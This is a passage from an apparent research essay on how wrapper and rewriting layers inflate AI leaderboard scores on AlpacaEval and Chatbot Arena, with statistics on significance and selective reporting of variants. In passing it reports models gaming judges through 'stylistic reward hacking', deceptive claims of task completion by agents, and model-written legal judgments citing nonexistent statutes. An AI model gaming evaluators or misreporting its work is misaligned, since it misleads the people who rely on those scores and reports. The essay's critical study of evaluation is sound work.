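Models improve little when they revise their own work without help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, from law to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if it met every requirement. Models could revise over five turns, either without help or with a list of the requirements they had missed.

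| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The models have more trouble finding faults than fixing them. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria without explaining how to meet them, its pass rate rose to 75.8%. When they gave models half of the missing requirements, the models fixed those and mostly didn't fix the others. The scores in the last column are upper limits because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own faults.

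Good feedback doesn't always lead models to correct their mistakes either. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept wrong answers even after receiving critiques written with access to the correct answers.

A layer on a preference leaderboard normally receives only the prompt and the first answer, so it is in the same position as the unaided models. It could do better if it ran code, searched the web or used a stronger model, but the improvement from a stronger model may not depend on the draft at all. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) divides the gain from a second pass into the parts due to answering the question afresh, to the revision format and to the draft's content. Weak drafts added little to what a stronger reviser could do alone. Good drafts helped a weaker reviser, but its own fresh attempts were worse than the drafts.

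A developer who puts a strong rewriter on top of a weak model is mostly measuring the rewriter. If a small rewriter like Aligner-2B edits drafts from GPT-4 Turbo, most of the correct content must come from the drafts. The rewriter can still correct an occasional error, but a large gain in accuracy would be surprising.

### A rewriting layer that people found useful

The best evidence that a rewriting layer can help readers comes from a study of AI agents, which carry out a task and then report to the user. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the replies of eight models once each, at 256 points in their work. The share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 36%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 10 to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 72% to 47% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 25% to 13%.

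A model counted these failures, and five human annotators confirmed the result. They labelled both versions of 83 replies, but each annotator saw only one version of any reply and didn't know whether it was the original or the rewrite. This is a stricter test than asking which of two answers looks better, because annotators can't favour a rewrite just for being longer or tidier than an original they haven't seen. The rewrites also contained fewer errors and omissions.

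The layer had a great advantage over those on AlpacaEval because it could read the record of the agent's work. If a reply mentioned a file or name the user had never seen, the rewriter could look it up and explain it. A layer without that record would have to guess or leave the reference unexplained. The study shows that rewriting can make strong models' answers more useful when the rewriter has the relevant information, which also mattered in RefineBench.

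### Whether style counts as quality

Part of that improvement came from presentation. The agent had the information, and the rewriter put it where the user could find it. People who consider style part of quality can cite cases like this.

AlpacaEval's developers once took a similar view. According to Dubois and colleagues, they did not correct for length and style at first because human annotators had similar preferences to the automatic judge in the data they analysed.

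Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that probably would not have worked on people. A feature such as length can be a good guide to human preferences at first, then become a worse one once developers optimise for it. People and judges may both prefer some formatting, but that agreement has been checked only for the amounts that models used at the time. In Soumik's small comparison, most of the judges already favoured markdown far more strongly than the two human readers did. A post-processing layer tuned to those judges would keep adding formatting well after readers had stopped caring.

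Feuer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model ranked above a version of GPT-4 in their tests by giving verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers to every prompt. They call this "stylistic reward hacking".

Human preferences are not a perfect standard either. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Voters may have been choosing by appearance, or the better answers may also have been longer and better organised. The votes would look the same in both cases, so the researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

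Experts can sometimes separate style from correctness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Board, which includes writing a legal judgment. None wrote a judgment that was both consistent and based on the right provisions, and some cited statutes that don't exist. The examining committee still rated their style and language as exceptionally good. The paper warns that such texts could give people without legal training a false sense of correctness. It didn't test such readers, but the risk is plausible because they would see the same polished language and couldn't check the law.

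Good presentation is therefore most useful when the content is right. Bold type makes the boiling point in the Mont Blanc answer easier to find, which helps readers if the figure is 85 °C but makes the mistake more memorable if it is 95 °C. Voters choosing the better-looking answer can't distinguish these cases unless they know the temperature. To show that a layer makes answers clearer, a developer needs readers to report whether they understood the answers and could use them. Any claim that it also makes answers more accurate requires a fact check.

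## What a score gained with a wrapper is evidence of

Aligner-2B's 3.3-point gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is direct evidence only that a GPT-4 Turbo judge scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers slightly higher after the layer had edited them. Ji and colleagues list the gain among the results for what they call a new "alignment paradigm", which is a much larger claim. There are several claims of intermediate strength between these two.

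| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This judge prefers the composite's answers on these prompts | A prompt-by-prompt comparison that rules out chance |
| Other judges would prefer them | Verdicts on the same answers from other developers' models |
| People would prefer them | Blind votes on the same answers |
| The answers are more correct or safer | Known answers, expert checks and harmful prompts |
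| The upstream model is better | The model's scores without the wrapper |
| The method improves alignment | Tests of honesty, harm and behaviour, including attempts to get around the layer |

The composite is the upstream model plus its wrapper.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Two judges may rank two systems in the same order but disagree about the gap between them. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. But Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 with itself as judge and 2.0 with Mistral Large as judge. A 3.3-point gain measured with one judge could be several times larger with another, or close to zero.

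To show that people prefer the wrapper's answers, the developer needs votes from readers who don't know which system wrote each answer. Agreement among model judges doesn't show this, because models share tastes that people lack. A high correlation with human rankings doesn't show it either, because it describes ordinary models rather than the effect of one wrapper.

Those readers may miss a correction or dislike a blunt but correct answer, so correctness needs a separate test. The closest available check for Aligner-2B is TruthfulQA, where the wrapper made GPT-4's answers slightly less truthful (−0.5%).

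Even a proven gain in accuracy is a gain for the composite system, because the wrapper leaves the upstream model's weights unchanged. A selector is a partial exception. If it finds a correct answer among sixteen drafts, the upstream model can produce one, though it may not do so on a typical attempt. Ji and colleagues also propose training the upstream model on Aligner's corrections. That could improve the model itself, and testing the retrained model without the layer would show whether it did.

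Alignment covers more than any of these tests measures. On HarmfulQA, Aligner-7B made Llama2-7B-Chat's answers more harmless by a net 22.1% but less helpful by a net 5.7%, so a layer can improve one part of alignment and damage another. AlpacaEval's maintainers advise against using their benchmark to decide whether to release a model. For AI agents, the Alignment Index that Arena launched in October 2026 is a closer measure, because it tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion in real sessions. A layer that edits only the final message couldn't undo an unauthorised action, and anyone with direct access to the upstream model could skip the layer.

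### Whether 3.3 points could be chance

Even the weakest claim requires the gain to be larger than random variation would produce. Suppose the judge gives a plain yes or no on each of 805 independent prompts. A win rate p then has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / 805 )

The standard error is about 1.75 points for both win rates, 55.0% and 58.3%. If the two were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(1.75² + 1.75²), or about 2.5 points. The 3.3-point gain is 1.3 times that standard error. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five.

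The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because AlpacaEval 2.0's graded preferences can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and so vary less than verdicts that are all 0 or 1. If their standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.5, each standard error falls to 1.4 points. If almost all of the judge's preferences are close to 0 or 1, the standard error hardly falls.

The two entries also answered the same instructions. When the baseline's answer is very good, both entries tend to lose, and this shared effect cancels if the tester subtracts one score from the other prompt by prompt. The average difference has a variance of

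(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρ · σ_a · σ_b) / 805

Here σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two entries' scores across prompts, and ρ is the correlation between those scores, which should be high for a layer that edits lightly. AlpacaEval's software raises ρ by using the instruction to determine the order in which the judge sees the answers. It also reuses stored verdicts, so an answer that the layer leaves unchanged can keep its old score and add no noise.

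The table shows how much this matters for a 3.3-point gain. The correlations and the graded standard deviation of 0.4 are illustrative.

| Correlation ρ | Yes or no: standard error | 95% interval | Graded: standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −1.6 to 8.2 | 2.0 | −0.6 to 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 to 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 to 5.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 to 5.0 |

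The same gain is inconclusive in the first row and clear in the last. Two win rates aren't enough to calculate ρ, so the test requires the per-prompt results. AlpacaEval asks contributors to submit these, which lets outsiders compare any two public entries.

Aligner's gain is length-controlled, so each win rate comes from a fitted regression rather than a simple average. A tester can still bootstrap the gain by drawing 805 instructions at random with replacement, refitting both regressions, recording the difference between the win rates, and repeating this many times. The spread of the differences gives a confidence interval for the gain.

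That interval doesn't account for the chance that a model will answer the same prompt differently on another day. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn that this can change the score slightly on a rerun. The result also applies only to prompts similar to AlpacaEval's, which the maintainers describe as simple instruction-following tasks that may not represent advanced use.

A real gain of this size would be modest. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can predict the result between any two entries. If we leave out the instruction term, the composite's 58.3% and plain GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0% against the common baseline imply that the composite would beat plain GPT-4 Turbo about 53% of the time.

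### Publishing the best of many attempts

These intervals assume that the developer tested one layer. AlpacaEval's maintainers put the cost of a run at under $10 and the time at under three minutes, and they recommend the benchmark for frequent checks during development. Judging 27 versions of a layer would therefore cost less than $270, on top of generating the answers. If all 27 were useless and their errors independent, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant gain is

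1 − 0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.50

To keep the usual 5% error rate across all 27 tests, the best layer would have to gain about 3.1 standard errors instead of 2. With a standard error of 1.1 points, that is about 3.5 points, slightly more than Aligner gained. There is no sign that Ji and colleagues chose from that many, but a reader can't judge a score properly without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

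The number 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the site's vision leaderboard. Meta didn't have to publish the scores of variants it left unreleased, so it could have released whichever scored highest. Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had this opportunity, but they couldn't measure how much it gained because they couldn't see the private scores.

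"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses simulation to estimate how much testing several variants can raise a score, but its figures conflict. Its summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, and the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. The researchers also ran an experiment with their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

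Arena replied that the identical copies' error margins, each about ±21 points, overlap, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This doesn't refute Singh and colleagues' argument that a developer can pick whichever copy happens to score higher. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one of the larger models.

In its own simulation, Arena estimated the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it argued that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It added that any provider may test several variants. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes random error with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

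Arena is right that these are different effects. New votes will lower the score of a variant that was lucky, but not of one that voters really prefer. If the goal is to predict votes, the preferred variant's score isn't inflated. But if the variants differ mainly in tone and layout, the developer has selected the style that the board's voters prefer, and further votes on the same board won't reveal that.

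Arena's defence is also weaker for AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions and judge stay the same, so there is no new evidence to correct a lucky result. A developer can get new evidence by choosing the best layer on half of the instructions and reporting its score on the other half, although this raises a standard error of 1.1 points to about 1.6.

Both parties had a stake in the argument, since several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on the board, and Arena was defending its own product. Willison (2025), an outside commentator, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that he thought Arena's first public response avoided cherry-picking. He asked for a note beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including permanent publication of every score and a cap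 on the number of variants tested at a time, for example three.

### Ranking a model and ranking a system

Each score measures a whole system, including any wrapper, but users usually read it as a measure of the model, as Dubois and colleagues warned. Someone choosing a model to build on needs a comparison in which only the weights differ, while someone choosing a finished service cares about the whole system and can reasonably give credit for a wrapper.

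Ji and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo with Aligner scored above GPT-4o without it. One system beat another, but this doesn't make GPT-4 Turbo the better model, because GPT-4o might also have gained from Aligner. A fair ranking of the models would use Aligner with both or with neither.

A similar confusion can arise without a wrapper. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, but the version tested was not the one Meta released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

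Newer Arena entries often name the system more precisely. In July 2026 Arena listed GPT-5.6 Sol by itself and with "codex-harness", the software around OpenAI's coding agent. It also lists Claude Opus 5 separately at two effort levels, and in 2025 it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because they ran on different hosts. Entries for wrapped chat models could likewise name the wrapper.

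### Counting cost, delay and access to the judge

A wrapper adds computation to every request, whereas training happens only once. Ji and colleagues emphasise how few resources Aligner takes to train, estimating that direct preference optimisation of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11.25 times the training resources of Aligner-7B, and reinforcement learning from human feedback takes 22.5 times. The extra computation per request is probably small when a two-billion-parameter layer edits a much larger model's answers, but it is large for a best-of-16 entry and for the full Mixture-of-Agents system, which generates thirteen texts to produce one answer.

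A fair test gives the upstream model the same compute budget as the wrapper. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Self-MoA, which merges samples from one model, beat a mixture of several models by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Someone who compared the mixture only with a single ordinary answer might have credited the variety of models for a gain that came from extra samples.

Wrappers that use the same amount of computation can delay the user by different amounts. A system can generate several drafts in parallel, but a rewriter has to wait for the first answer to finish. If the upstream model takes eight seconds to write an answer, a user who could have started reading almost at once sees nothing for at least eight seconds. AlpacaEval's win rate doesn't include this wait, so developers should report the time to the first visible word as well as the total time.

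A developer who has tuned a layer on thousands of the judge's verdicts also has an advantage over one who hasn't, and a selector that queries the judge about each draft gives a still larger advantage. Either method might produce better answers, but the same judge can't provide independent evidence of that. The developer should report how the layer used the judge and then test the layer with a different judge on new prompts.

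### What leaderboards require of composite entries

AlpacaEval's submission instructions don't require developers to list the models behind an entry or report how many versions they tried, so the Aligner and Self-MoA developers named their wrappers voluntarily.

Arena has had stricter rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which is no longer in force, let outside developers enter a service built on other companies' models if they named every model used and kept the service unchanged while it was listed. The board labelled such services "third-party". An Aligner service built on GPT-4 Turbo could have qualified.

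A model with a wrapper probably couldn't enter Arena's leaderboard today. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, accepted any generally available model and let the provider choose a system prompt. By late October, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricted the board to "first-party foundation models" and no longer mentioned letting providers choose a system prompt. Providers that put a model on Arena before its release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ.

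These rules keep out wrappers that outsiders build around someone else's model. They do not explicitly ban a company from running a rewriting layer inside its own service, and they do not require the company to disclose one. The rule about identical versions would at least ensure that the public gets the same layer as the voters.

Arena has also partly addressed private testing. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This deals with lucky scores, but providers may still test several variants and withdraw them, and the policy doesn't require Arena to publish how many there were or how they scored.

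### What a credible report should disclose

A developer who claims that a wrapper improves answers should publish:

- the exact versions, prompts and settings of the upstream model and every other model in the system, with the wrapper in the entry's name;
- each upstream answer, the final answer and the judge's verdict on both, prompt by prompt;
- raw and length-controlled win rates with and without the wrapper, and a paired interval for each difference;
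- how many versions the developer tried, which prompts decided the winner, and the scores of the rejected versions;
- any use of the judge, or of text from its model family, in building or running the wrapper;
- the cost and delay per answer, and the upstream model's score on the same budget;
- results for the placebo and style-only rewrites, if the developer credits better content;
- human votes, known-answer tests or safety tests, whichever match the claim.

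Some of this is expensive, but a small team that can't afford human votes can still make a narrower claim. Publishing the answers and verdicts costs almost nothing and lets other researchers calculate the paired interval, measure changes in length and formatting, check facts, and send the same answers to another judge.
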